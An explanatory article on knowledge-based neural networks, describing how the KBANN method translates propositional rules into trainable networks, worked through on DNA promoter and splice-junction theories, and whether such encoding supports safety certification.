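# Knowledge-based neural networks: building domain rules into a network, and whether that helps certify it

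## Rules, neural networks and what it means to certify them

A knowledge-based neural network begins as a set of rules. Experts write rules for deciding a task, a translation procedure turns them into units, connections and starting weights, and training on examples then adjusts the weights. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed a well-known procedure of this kind, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), at the University of Wisconsin around 1990. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) aimed to build accurate classifiers and tested the method on finding functional sites in DNA.

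Safety engineers, including Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York, later saw another use for the idea. A network that starts out as rules a person can read might also be easier to approve for work in which a wrong answer can hurt someone. Understanding why requires a little logic, some knowledge of how networks learn, and a few terms from safety engineering.

### Rules and domain theories

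The rules in question are propositional Horn clauses. A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the table is fragile". A Horn clause lists one or more propositions as conditions and draws a single conclusion when all of them hold. The conditions are its antecedents and the conclusion is its consequent. In the notation of Prolog, a logic programming language, the consequent comes first:

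`unsafe :- fragile, heavier.`

The clause means that putting the box on the table is unsafe if the table is fragile and the box is heavier than the table. Logicians also write it as "not fragile, or not heavier, or unsafe". Written this way, a Horn clause has at most one part without a "not".

A propositional clause contains no variables, so it can describe this box and this table but cannot express a law about every pair of objects x and y. Towell and Shavlik accept this restriction because the neural learning algorithms of their day could not handle variables. They also allow negated antecedents such as "not cracked", which a strict definition of a Horn clause excludes. In their scheme, "not cracked" holds when the facts and rules do not yield "cracked".

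Rules can build on one another. Suppose the expert adds two more:

`fragile :- glass_top.`
`fragile :- cracked.`

Two rules with the same consequent act as an "or". Given a glass-topped table and a box heavier than the table, one first deduces the intermediate conclusion "fragile", then uses it to deduce the final answer, "unsafe".

A set of rules like this is called a domain theory. It states what people know about a task, and it may be incomplete or partly wrong. The term comes from explanation-based learning, a branch of machine learning from the 1980s in which a program uses its rules to prove that a single example belongs to a category, then generalises from the proof. The stacking rules above are a simplified variant of an example in *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986). The paper's version includes rules that calculate an object's weight from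 its volume and density, and that give every end table a default weight of 5.

Mitchell and his co-authors thought it unrealistic to expect a complete and correct theory for most real tasks, and they distinguished several ways a theory can fall short. Theories of the stock market are incomplete because none can prove why a particular share doubled in a year, though even a weak one suggests that the company's cash matters and that its president's middle initial does not. The rules of chess are complete, but nobody could use them to prove that a given opening move is good, because the proof would be far too long. The stacking theory is inconsistent because it can give an end table of known volume and density two different weights, the computed one and the default of 5.

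The three rules above also have faults. A heavy box may tip a sturdy three-legged table, and no rule covers that case. A good glass table may well carry a box slightly heavier than itself, but the first rule gives the wrong answer there. Checking the deductions will not expose either fault, because every step follows from the rules.

### Units, layers and backpropagation

A neural network consists of simple units joined by links. Each link has a weight, a number that training can change. A unit adds up the activations of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight on its link, and compares the sum with a number of its own, the bias. In the form that Towell and Shavlik use, for a unit i:

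net input of i = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ aⱼ

activation of i = 1 / (1 + e^−(net input of i − biasᵢ))

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j and wⱼᵢ is the weight on the link from j to i. The second line is the logistic function. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and passes through one half where the net input equals the bias, so the bias works as a soft threshold. (Many texts add the bias instead of subtracting it, which only flips its sign.)

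Such a unit can imitate a rule. For example, a unit for "unsafe" might have two inputs, "fragile" and "heavier", each 1 when true and 0 when false. Both weights are 6 and the bias is 9.

| fragile | heavier | net input − bias | activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.953 |

The unit's activation is close to 1 only when both antecedents hold. It never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so a second unit that takes this activation as input receives 0.953 instead of the logical value "true".

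A layered network has input units at the bottom, output units at the top and hidden units between them, with links running only upward. The training examples specify the inputs and the desired outputs, but not what the hidden units should do. Working that out was long the hard part of training, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described a procedure for it in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986).

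Backpropagation works in two passes. In the forward pass the network computes its activations layer by layer from an example. The error for that example is half the sum, over the output units, of (a − d)², where d is the desired activation. In the backward pass the procedure works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. For an output unit the derivative of the error with respect to the net input is

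δ = (a − d) · a · (1 − a)

and the derivative with respect to a weight on an incoming link is δ times the activation at the lower end of that link. For a hidden unit, the procedure replaces (a − d) with a sum over the units above it, each unit's δ times the weight on the connecting link. This carries the error down through as many layers as there are. Every weight then moves a small step against its derivative, and the whole cycle repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of sweeps through the examples.

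One step on the "unsafe" unit shows how training can change a rule. Suppose that in one example the table was sturdy, the box was heavier, and the table tipped over. The desired activation is 1 and the unit gives 0.047, so δ is about −0.043. The weight on "heavier" increases slightly and the bias decreases slightly. The weight on "fragile" does not change, because that input was 0. After enough such examples, "heavier" alone will activate the unit, and its weights will no longer express the expert's rule. That may be an improvement, since the expert had forgotten about tipping, but the update depends only on the error and the activations, not on what the rule means.

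Hidden units in an ordinary network have no meaning at first but can acquire one. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its centre. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, the network solved the task with two hidden units, whose weights were equal in size and opposite in sign on either side of the midpoint. A reader can see how this solution works from a diagram of the weights. A larger network learned the relations in an English and an Italian family tree. One of its hidden units came to separate the two nationalities, and another came to mark a person's generation. The researchers discovered these roles by inspecting the weights after training, which they had made easier by shrinking every weight slightly at each update.

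### Why researchers combined the two

Towell and Shavlik compare two ways of building an expert program to two ways of teaching a student: telling her the definition of a category, or showing her many labelled examples. Programs built the first way, such as expert systems, generally treat their rules as complete and correct, so they fail where the rules are incomplete or wrong. Covering a domain thoroughly may take thousands of interacting rules, which can make the program intolerably slow to run. The rules are also hard to correct, because changing one can have unexpected effects.

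Learning from examples alone has different problems. It needs many examples, and the result depends on which features someone chose to record. A suitable choice of features can make even a computer and a cookie look similar. Rare exceptions may hardly appear even in a large collection, which matters for safety because the dangerous cases are often rare. Neural networks had further problems. They trained slowly, the outcome could depend heavily on the initial weights, nobody had a general method for choosing the number and arrangement of units, and the finished network was often very difficult to interpret.

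Rules and examples can offset each other's weaknesses. Rules can point to the relevant features, suggest useful intermediate conclusions and cover uncommon cases, while examples can correct the rules. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, describes prior knowledge as "worth" some number of training examples, which matters most when examples are expensive, as in protein folding. Accuracy was also a practical reason to try networks on tasks that people normally describe in symbols. Comparisons from 1989 onward had given mixed results, but Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, concludes from them that networks were at least comparable in accuracy to decision trees on such tasks. He divides the combined approach into three stages: inserting the rules into a network, refining the network on examples, and extracting rules from the result.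 By his account, the original motive was the faulty-theory problem of explanation-based learning.

The first of those stages was about half a century old by then. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a neuron as an all-or-none device that fires when enough of its inputs fire, and let each firing stand for a proposition. They proved that a propositional logic with time steps can describe the behaviour of every net without loops, and that for every expression of that logic one can build such a net that realises it, possibly with some delay.

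*Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene, 1951), a RAND Corporation working paper, describes a neural net that looks very much like a rule. Three neurons, J, K and L, excite a neuron P, two others, M and N, inhibit it, and P has a threshold of 3. P fires exactly when J, K and L all fired one moment earlier and neither M nor N did. The same design works for any number of negated conditions and one or more plain ones. Another small net in the paper handles "or".

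Both papers concern units with hard thresholds. McCulloch and Pitts also assume that the structure of the net does not change with time. They knew that learning alters real nervous systems, so they substituted an equivalent fictitious net whose connections and thresholds are fixed. Towell and Shavlik credit these predecessors with translating rules into neural structures, and claim training the resulting networks as their own contribution. To train them, they replaced the hard threshold with the logistic function and let the weights change, so the old theorems do not automatically apply to a trained KBANN network.

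### Hazards, evidence and approval

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances. For example, if a warehouse robot stacks boxes on tables, one hazard is a heavy box on a fragile table where people walk past. In this example, a neural network flags the unsafe placements.

Testing means running the system on selected inputs and comparing its answers with the right ones. A thousand correct answers show that the network is right on those thousand placements and, if the sample is fair, are evidence of how often it errs on similar ones. They do not rule out an error on the next input.

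Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the network satisfies a stated property for all inputs in a stated set. For the robot, the property might be that the network outputs "unsafe" whenever its inputs describe a fragile table and a heavier box. The proof covers only the stated property. If the camera mistakes glass for wood, the inputs no longer describe a fragile table, so the network can output "safe" and the robot can break the table without violating the property.

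A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It can draw on tests and proofs, but it must also cover the camera, the floor plan and the people. If the use changes, for example from a closed warehouse to a shop, the old case may no longer apply.

Certification is an authority's acceptance that a system meets the requirements for its use, based on evidence the developer submits. A proof or a safety case can support certification, but neither certifies the system by itself, because the authority must still judge the evidence.

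### The argument for certifying through rules

The hope that rules make a network easier to certify rests on a chain of claims. The chain runs from the expert's rules to the initial network, through training, back out to a set of rules, and from there to a statement about safety. Set out in full, it needs four premises:

1. Exact encoding: before training, the network gives the same answer as the rules for every input.
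2. Preserved meaning: after training, each unit that stood for a consequent still stands for it, even if the conditions that activate the unit have changed. The unit named "fragile" still tracks fragility.
3. Faithful reading back: the rules that engineers extract from the trained network describe what it actually computes. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the extracted rules and the network give the same answer.
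4. A sound step from rules to safety: if engineers analyse the extracted rules and find every identified hazard under control, their finding supports a safety claim about the network that will actually run.

The second and third premises depend on each other. Shavlik points out that anyone who reuses the hidden units' original names in the extracted rules has to make sure that each name still matches its unit after training.

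There are two other ways to work towards the same goal. One is a guarantee by construction, where the architecture enforces a property for every input and every setting of the trainable weights. For example, the robot's designers could add a fixed final stage that outputs "unsafe" whenever the inputs indicate a fragile table and a heavier box, whatever the trained part has computed. The other is direct proof, which treats the trained network, unchanged, as a mathematical function and verifies that the property holds. Direct proof requires a precise property and a precise set of inputs, but no one has to know what any hidden unit means.

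## How KBANN translates rules into a network

KBANN takes a domain theory and a list of the features that describe each example, and produces a network with a weight on every link and a bias on every unit, ready to be trained by backpropagation. Towell and Shavlik divide the translation into seven steps. Steps 1 and 2 build a network meant to produce the same outputs as the rules. Steps 3 to 7 enlarge it, because the rules are probably incomplete and backpropagation can only adjust units and links that already exist.

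They illustrate the steps with five rules:

```
Y :- S, T.
Z :- Y, not X.
B :- C, D.
B :- E, F, G.
A :- B, Z.
```

A is the final conclusion, and B, Z and Y are intermediate conclusions. The other eight letters stand for facts that come with each example. B follows either from C and D, or from E, F and G.

### Step 1: rewriting alternatives

Linking all five facts directly to a single unit for B fails, as Towell and Shavlik show with a slightly larger case. Suppose a conclusion K follows from facts 1, 2 and 3 together, or from facts 4, 5, 6 and 7 together, and all seven facts link directly to K with the same weight ω. Facts 1, 2 and 3 contribute 3ω, so the bias has to be below 3ω for them to activate K. But facts 1, 3, 4 and 7 contribute 4ω, so they also activate K without satisfying either rule. A bias high enough to prevent this would also stop both rules from activating K.

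Unequal weights do not help either. Neither {1, 2, 4, 5} nor {3, 6, 7} completes a rule, so the weights in each set must add up to no more than the bias. Together these sets contain every fact once, so all seven weights must add up to at most twice the bias. But {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6, 7} each complete a rule, so the weights in each must add up to more than the bias. These sets also contain every fact once, so the same seven weights would have to add up to more than twice the bias as well, which is impossible for a single unit.

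KBANN therefore looks for consequents that have more than one rule. If one of those rules has several antecedents, KBANN invents a new term to stand for the whole group. In the example, the two rules for B become four:

```
B :- B'.
B :- B''.
B' :- C, D.
B'' :- E, F, G.
```

B now requires at least one of its antecedents, while B′ and B″ each require all of theirs. The rules for A, Z and Y do not change because each is the only rule for its consequent.

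### Step 2: mapping rules to units, links and biases

KBANN then builds the network from the rewritten rules. Facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and final conclusions become output units. A link connects each antecedent to its consequent.

For a conjunction, a rule whose antecedents must all hold, KBANN uses these settings:

- weight ω on the link from each positive antecedent
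- weight −ω on the link from each negated antecedent
- bias (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of positive antecedents

For a disjunction, a set of alternatives any one of which is enough, every link has weight ω and the bias is ω/2.

Treating active units as exactly 1 and inactive ones as exactly 0 shows why the conjunction works. When every antecedent holds, the net input is Pω, which exceeds the bias by ω/2. If one positive antecedent is false, or one negated antecedent is true, the net input drops by ω and is ω/2 below the bias. Further failures lower it more. In a disjunction, one true alternative gives a net input of ω, which is also ω/2 above the bias. If no alternative is true, the net input is 0, which is below the bias.

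Towell and Shavlik commonly set ω to 4, which they found worked well in experiments. The "unsafe" unit in the stacking example, with two weights of 6 and a bias of 9, uses the same construction with ω = 6. Towell and Shavlik refer to Towell's doctoral thesis, *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks* (1991), for the proofs that the translation is correct. The argument above is only an idealisation for logistic units, because at ω = 4 a unit whose input is 2 above its bias has an activation of 0.88 rather than 1.

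With ω = 4 the example network has the following settings:

| Unit | Links from the rules, with weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| B′ | C (4), D (4) | 6 |
| B″ | E (4), F (4), G (4) | 10 |
| Y | S (4), T (4) | 6 |
| B | B′ (4), B″ (4) | 2 |
| Z | Y (4), X (−4) | 2 |
| A | B (4), Z (4) | 6 |

Suppose C, D, S and T are true and the other facts are false. B′ and Y each receive 8 against a bias of 6 and become active. B receives 4 from B′, and Z receives 4 from Y, both against a bias of 2, so they become active too. A then receives 8 against a bias of 6 and becomes active, which agrees with the rules.

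If X is also true, Z receives 4 − 4 = 0 and stays inactive, so A receives only 4 and stays inactive. If instead the true facts are C, E, F, S and T, B′ receives 4, below its threshold of 6, and B″ receives 8, below its threshold of 10. Neither alternative for B is active, so A stays inactive. With a single shared unit for B, the three facts C, E and F would have given that unit more input than the valid pair C and D.

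KBANN also accepts M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of the N listed conditions are true. Every link again has weight ω, and the bias is (M − ½)ω. For "at least 2 of B, C, D and E", the bias is 3ω/2, or 6 at ω = 4. Towell and Shavlik (1993) point out in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that a conjunction is the case M = N and a disjunction is the case M = 1.

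One M-of-N rule can replace many ordinary rules. The 1994 paper's second DNA task is to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a gene's message. One rule for this task requires that at least 6 of 10 neighbouring positions hold a C or a T. Writing it as ordinary conjunctions would take 210 rules, one for each way of choosing 6 positions out of 10. The network represents it with a single unit that has a bias of 22 and ten links, each from a small disjunction that stands for "C or T" at one position.

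A rule whose only antecedent is negated needs its own unit when other rules can prove the same conclusion. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier conference paper, Towell and Shavlik translate a theory in which B follows from "not H" alone, or from "not F" and G. They insert a new unit for each alternative, even though step 1, as worded in the 1994 paper, would leave the first rule unchanged because it has only one antecedent. If H linked straight to B with weight −4 and B had the disjunctive bias of 2, B would be inactive whenever H was false and the other alternative failed, even though the rules prove B in that case. An intermediate unit for "not H" has P = 0, so its bias is −2 and it is active unless H is true.

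### Steps 3 to 7: making room for what the rules leave out

After step 2, the network contains everything in the rules and nothing else. If the experts overlooked a feature or an intermediate conclusion, training cannot add it because the network has no link for it.

Step 3 numbers the units by level, which is the length of the longest path down to an input unit. Later steps use these numbers to decide where to add units and links. In the example, B′, B″ and Y are at level 1, B and Z at level 2, and A at level 3. Z has a direct link from the input X, but its longest path runs through Y, so it is at level 2. Using the longest path ensures that every unit has a higher level than the units it depends on.

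The numbering assumes that every chain of reasoning runs from inputs to outputs, but real theories sometimes contain an antecedent that no rule or feature defines, or a conclusion that no other rule uses. KBANN connects such an antecedent to every input unit and such a conclusion to every output unit, with low weights in both cases.

Step 4 adds hidden units, but only if the user specifies how many to add and at which levels. These units let the network learn intermediate conclusions that the experts did not write down. Mooney and Shavlik (2021), in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, describe them as a way to allow for missing rules. Towell and Shavlik made the step optional because the conclusions already named in the rules are often enough, and they thought the question of how best to add units had been only partly explored. Their example adds one unit, called H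 here, at level 1.

Step 5 adds input units for features that no rule mentions but that a domain expert believes are relevant. In the stacking example, no rule mentions how many legs the table has. Without an input for this, the network cannot learn that the number of legs matters, even if it is trained on examples of three-legged tables that tipped.

Step 6 links every unit at one level to every unit at the next level up, wherever a link is missing. The new links have weight 0, so they leave the network's answers unchanged. A link with weight 0 still differs from no link at all, because backpropagation can change a weight of 0 as readily as any other. The link from "three legs" to an intermediate conclusion can therefore grow as soon as the examples call for it. In the worked example, step 6 adds these links:

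| Unit | Level | Links added with weight 0 |
|---|---|---|
| B′ | 1 | E, F, G, S, T, X |
| B″ | 1 | C, D, S, T, X |
| Y | 1 | C, D, E, F, G, X |
| H | 1 | all eight inputs |
| B | 2 | Y, H |
| Z | 2 | B′, B″, H |
| A | 3 | none |

The finished network has 43 links, only 13 of which come from the rules. Towell and Shavlik tried several schemes for adding links and found that linking adjacent levels worked slightly better than the others. Rules that the user marks as definitional get no extra links, because training must not change them.

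Step 7 adds a small random number to every weight and bias. The numbers are too small to affect what the network computes before training, but they let otherwise identical units learn different things. Without the random numbers, if the user had asked for two extra hidden units at level 1, both would start with the same links, the same zero weights and the same bias. They would then have the same activation on every example and receive the same correction, so they would stay identical throughout training and be no more useful than one unit.

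### A real domain theory: the promoter rules

The rules that Towell and Shavlik used most concern promoters, short stretches of DNA just ahead of a gene, where a protein called RNA polymerase attaches. The task is to decide whether a sequence of 57 nucleotides (the letters A, G, C and T) contains a promoter. Their colleague Michiel Noordewier derived fourteen rules from the biological literature. Ten of them are:

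```
promoter     :- contact, conformation.
contact      :- minus-35, minus-10.

minus-35     :- @-37 'CTTGAC'.
minus-35     :- @-36 'TTGACA'.
minus-35     :- @-36 'TTG*CA'.
minus-35     :- @-36 'TTGAC'.

minus-10     :- @-14 'TATAAT'.
minus-10     :- @-13 'TATAAT'.
minus-10     :- @-13 'TA*A*T'.
minus-10     :- @-12 'TA***T'.
```

The number after @ is a position, counted from the site where the cell starts to read the gene. Negative positions come before that site and positive ones after it. Biologists do not use a position 0, so the 57 positions run from −50 to −1 and from +1 to +7. The letters fill consecutive positions from the one given, and an asterisk allows any nucleotide. For example, `@-36 'TTGAC'` requires T at −36 and −35, G at −34, A at −33 and C at −32. The names minus-35 and minus-10 refer to regions roughly 35 and 10 nucleotides before the start, where the polymerase must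 bind to the DNA.

The other four rules give alternative ways to prove conformation. Each row below is one rule, and a sequence must match every pattern in the row:

| First pattern | Second pattern | Third pattern |
|---|---|---|
| `CAA*TT*AC` from −47 | `G***T*C` from −22 | `GCGCC*CC` from −8 |
| `A****T` from −49 | `T****A**T*TG` from −27 | `A` at −1 |
| `A***A` from −45 | `T***T*AA**T` from −28 | `T` at −4 |
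| `AA**A` from −45 | none | none |

Each of the 57 positions becomes four input units, one for each nucleotide, which makes 228 units in total. If the sequence has an A at position −45, the unit for "A at −45" is 1 and the units for G, C and T at −45 are 0. An antecedent such as "A at −45" therefore has its own unit, where its link can start. Coding the letters as numbers from 1 to 4 in a single unit would not give each antecedent its own unit, and would impose an order on the letters that has no biological meaning.

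All twelve rules for minus-35, minus-10 and conformation have several antecedents and share their consequent with other rules, so step 1 creates twelve new terms. The units for these terms form level 1. Minus-35, minus-10 and conformation are at level 2, contact is at level 3, and promoter is at level 4.

At ω = 4, the unit for `TTGAC` has five links of weight 4 and a bias of 18. The longest conformation rule specifies 17 nucleotides, so its unit has a bias of 66 and receives 68 from a perfect match. One wrong letter reduces the input to 64, below the bias, and switches the unit off. The rules are so strict that, before training, they match none of the 53 promoters in Towell and Shavlik's data.

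Some of the rules are logically redundant. Any sequence that matches `@-37 'CTTGAC'` or `@-36 'TTGACA'` also matches `@-36 'TTGAC'`, so deleting the two longer rules would not change the theory's conclusions. In the network, however, each rule has its own unit, and minus-35 receives a stronger signal when a sequence matches several patterns than when it matches one. Training can also revise each pattern separately. Logically equivalent theories can therefore produce different networks, which may learn differently from the same examples.

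The rules cover 39 of the 57 positions, none of them after the start of the gene. Step 5 adds the other 18. Step 6 then links all 228 inputs to all twelve units at level 1, making 2,736 links, of which only 77 carry a weight from the rules. In their earlier conference paper, Towell and Shavlik report that the promoter network has 3,000 links. Most of the weights that training can adjust therefore have no counterpart in the biologists' rules.

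### Encoding other kinds of feature

A DNA position is a nominal feature, meaning that its value comes from a list with no particular order. KBANN handles five types of feature:

| Type | Example | Input units | When the value is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | red, blue or green | one per value; the true value's unit is 1, the others 0 | equal shares, here ⅓ each |
| Boolean | true or false | a single unit, 1 or 0 | 0.5 |
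| Hierarchical | styrofoam, a kind of insulating material | one for each item at every level of the hierarchy | equal shares within each level |
| Ordered | tiny, small, medium, large, huge | one per value, with activation halving at each step away from the true value | equal activations |
| Numeric | weight in kilograms | one for each subrange that the user defines | equal shares |

The equal shares keep the total activation of a feature's units at its usual level, so the network can't learn to recognise missing values from the total alone. Boolean features are an exception, because Towell and Shavlik preferred to use one fewer input unit.

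For a numeric feature with value v, KBANN first computes a closeness score for each subrange, from its lower limit l to its upper limit u:

z = 1 / (1 + e^(|v − (u + l)/2| / (u − l)))

The score is highest when v is at the middle of the subrange and falls with distance from the middle, measured in subrange widths. Each unit's activation is its z² divided by the sum of z² over all the feature's units, so the activations add up to 1. For example, if a user divides the weight of a box into the ranges 0–10, 10–20 and 20–30 kg, a 12 kg box gives the three units activations of about 0.33, 0.54 and 0.14.

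A 12 kg box fully satisfies an expert's condition "weight between 10 and 20 kg", yet the link carries 0.54 instead of 1. Soft boundaries are sensible for learning, because an 11 kg box hardly differs from a 9 kg one. But they fit the weight and bias formulas poorly, because those formulas are based on inputs of 0 and 1.

KBANN's halving scheme for ordered features conflicts with the way it translates rules about them. A rule can contain the antecedent "size less than bus", where the sizes are bread box, car, bus and house. KBANN gives the links from bus and house a weight of −ω, the links from bread box and car a weight of 0, and the unit a bias of −ω/2. This would work if exactly one size unit were active, but under the halving scheme a car also activates the bus unit at 0.5 and the house unit at 0.25. At ω = 4, the net input is −3 against a bias of −2, so the activation is 0.27. The unit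 is therefore closer to "false" than to "true", although a car is smaller than a bus. Towell and Shavlik implemented all five feature types but tested mainly nominal and Boolean features, where the problem does not arise as long as the values are known.

### What the rule language leaves out

The most serious restriction is that rules cannot contain variables. A rule about boxes and tables needs a separate copy for each box-table pair, so ten boxes and five tables would need fifty copies. A rule with variables can apply to any number of objects, but a network's size is usually fixed after training. Shavlik listed inserting rules with variables among the field's open problems.

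KBANN also forbids cycles, in which a conclusion helps to prove itself, directly or through other rules. Units in a cycle would have no definite level, and the forward pass would have no order in which to compute them. Towell and Shavlik consider this restriction a convenience for training rather than a fundamental limit, because versions of backpropagation for networks with loops already existed. Richard Maclin and Shavlik had extended the method to finite-state grammars, whose rules refer to the current state as well as the current input, and applied it to protein folding.

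Every link from a rule gets the same ω, so an expert cannot specify that one antecedent matters more than another. An expert also cannot mark a conclusion as only probably true. Towell and Shavlik suggest borrowing certainty factors, the numbers that expert systems such as MYCIN attached to rules to express how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. A link's weight would then depend on both ω and the factor. The bias formula, (P − ½)ω, would also have to change, because it works only when all the weights are equal. Mooney and Shavlik describe a system, RAPTURE, that revises certainty factors with an adapted form of backpropagation and can also add features to the rules.

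KBANN also has a weakness when the experts' rules lead straight from facts to final conclusions, with no intermediate conclusions, because the network can then end up with no hidden units. Such a network can learn only categories that one weighted sum and one threshold can separate, so it could not learn the conclusion K, with its two groups of facts. Step 1 reduces this problem by creating hidden units wherever alternatives have several antecedents each, and the user can ask for more in step 4. But the units added in step 4 start without any meaning, whereas an intermediate conclusion such as "contact" gives training a useful combination of features from the start.

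### Fu's method

Li-Min Fu, at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, worked on the same idea at about the same time. His *Integration of neural heuristics into knowledge-based inference* (1989) mapped a rule-based system into a neural architecture with the same structure and behaviour. Fu's rules could carry certainty factors, which KBANN's could not. For disjunctions he used activation functions that are not differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation could not pass an error through them. He therefore gave each layer only differentiable or only non-differentiable units, and trained the two kinds of layer by different methods. Towell and Shavlik report that this worked well in a medical diagnosis study, but they object that it ties the system to one learning procedure and so prevents it from using later advances in training. KBANN uses the logistic function for both "and" and "or", so any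 method that trains an ordinary layered network on labelled examples can train a KBANN network. According to Mooney and Shavlik, Fu's method could adjust the certainty factors but could not revise the structure of the rule base. KBANN's zero-weight links let training add antecedents that the experts left out.

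## When the initial network computes exactly its rules

Towell and Shavlik claim that the translated network responds "in exactly the same manner as the rules upon which it is based". If they are right, the first premise of the certification argument holds for every network that KBANN builds. Besides the proofs in Towell's thesis, they give an intuitive argument, in which they assume that a conjunction's true antecedents have activations of about 1 but don't specify how close to 1 they must be. Each logistic unit's activation falls a little short of 1, and the shortfall carries over to the next unit up.

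An encoding is exact if, for every combination of true and false facts, each rule unit's activation is above ½ when its consequent follows from the rules and below ½ when it does not. A unit's activation is ½ when its net input equals its bias, and Towell and Shavlik also used ½ as the threshold for reading the outputs of their splice-junction network. This test is lenient, since they describe rule units as having activations near one or near zero.

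### Losses along a chain of rules

In the worked example with C, D, S and T true and every other fact false, the rules prove B′ and Y, then B and Z, and finally A. The activations below follow from the formulas in Towell and Shavlik's paper, though the paper does not list them. The last row adds a hypothetical rule whose two antecedents are A and another conclusion with a proof just like A's.

| Unit | Net input − bias, ω = 4 | Activation, ω = 4 | Activation, ω = 8 |
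|---|---|---|---|
| B′ and Y | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.982 |
| B and Z | 1.52 | 0.82 | 0.979 |
| A | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.975 |
| conjunction of two units like A | −0.89 | 0.29 | 0.973 |

At ω = 4, the network still gets A right, although A's activation of 0.64 is hardly "near one". One deduction step later, the network misses a conclusion that follows from the rules, because that conclusion's unit has an activation of 0.29.

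A short calculation shows where the limit lies. Suppose a conjunction has P positive antecedents, all true, with activations a₁ to a_P. Its bias is (P − ½)ω, so

net input − bias = ω × (½ − total shortfall), where total shortfall = (1 − a₁) + … + (1 − a_P)

The unit is above ½ only if the shortfalls add up to less than one half. If the rule has a negated antecedent, any activation left over in that antecedent's unit also counts towards the total. Facts have no shortfall because their inputs are exactly 1 or 0. At ω = 4, a rule that combines A with one more fact would therefore be safe, with an activation of 0.63, but a rule that combines A with a similar conclusion would fail.

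By the same calculation, one conjunction can combine only a limited number of rule units. A unit such as B′, with an activation of 0.88, has a shortfall of 0.119. Four such shortfalls add up to 0.477, which is just within the limit, and the conjunction's activation is 0.52. Five add up to 0.596, and the activation drops to 0.41. So at ω = 4, a rule with five antecedents, each a conclusion drawn directly from facts, can fail on an input where all five are true.

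Disjunctions can fail in the opposite direction. When a conjunction of facts is missing one antecedent, its net input is 2 below its bias, so its activation is 0.119 instead of 0. If five alternatives for the same conclusion are each missing one fact, the disjunction receives 5 × 0.119 × 4 = 2.38 against a bias of 2, so its activation is 0.59 even though none of the alternatives holds. If the conclusion is "safe", this error is the more worrying of the two, because the network would classify a case as safe when the experts' rules do not.

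### The two DNA theories

The promoter theory has four levels of rules and narrowly passes the test at ω = 4. The weakest sequence that the rules accept matches `TTG*CA` in the minus-35 region, has the wrong letter at positions −37 and −33, and matches one short pattern each for minus-10 and conformation. It produces activations of 0.92 for minus-35, 0.82 for minus-10 and conformation, 0.73 for contact and 0.55 for promoter.

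The initial network reproduces its rules only because the minus-35 rules overlap. A sequence that matches `TTG*CA` but has the wrong letter at −33 also misses `TTGAC` and `TTGACA` by one letter each, and each near miss adds 0.119 to the sum that minus-35 receives. Without any such contributions, minus-35 would be at 0.82 and promoter at 0.46, so the network would reject a sequence that the rules accept. Deleting the two logically redundant rules, `CTTGAC` and `TTGACA`, would lower the score of the weakest accepted sequence to 0.51.

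Errors in the other direction are also small enough. Minus-35, minus-10 and conformation each have four alternatives, and four near misses raise a disjunction to at most 0.48. With one false antecedent at 0.48 and a true one below 1, the input to a two-antecedent conjunction cannot exceed its bias. The promoter encoding is therefore exact at ω = 4, as long as every letter in the sequence is known and the random numbers from step 7 are small enough.

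The splice-junction theory does not pass. One of its two final conclusions is E/I, the boundary where a retained stretch of DNA ends and a stretch that the cell cuts out begins. The rule is:

`E/I :- @-3 'MAGGTRAGT', not E/I-stop.`

M stands for "A or C" and R for "A or G". E/I-stop follows if the triplet `TAA`, `TAG` or `TGA` starts at position −3, −4 or −5, which gives nine alternatives. The sequence `TCAAGGTAAGT`, which runs from −5 to +6, matches all nine letters of the pattern and has no stop triplet starting at any of those three positions, so the rules prove E/I.

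With every rule weight at 4, the initial network gives a different answer, classifying the sequence as neither kind of splice junction. Four of the nine stop rules miss by one letter and four by two, which together give E/I-stop an activation of 0.49. In the E/I unit, the seven unambiguous letters contribute 1 each, the units for M and R contribute 0.88 each, and E/I-stop subtracts 0.49. The total is 8.27, below the required 8.5, so E/I has an activation of 0.29.

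Towell and Shavlik's claim of equivalence is thus too strong for the ω they commonly used, even for one of their own two test theories. This hardly matters for their purpose, because they expected training to correct the rules anyway. But it does matter for any argument that relies on the initial network computing exactly its rules.

### A larger ω and what it costs

Doubling ω to 8 fixes both failures. In the worked example, every unit in the chain then has an activation above 0.97, and the activation stays at about 0.97 however many two-antecedent conjunctions are added on top. For the splice-junction sequence, E/I-stop drops to 0.03 and E/I rises to 0.97.

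Larger weights slow learning. Backpropagation multiplies the error that passes through a hidden unit by a(1 − a), where a is the unit's activation, and this factor shrinks as the activation approaches 0 or 1. At B′ it is 0.105 when ω = 4 and 0.018 when ω = 8. Backpropagation also multiplies the error by the weight on each link it crosses, so the larger weights make up for part of the loss. For the same error signal at A, the correction to the weights into B′ is still about three times smaller at ω = 8 than at ω = 4.

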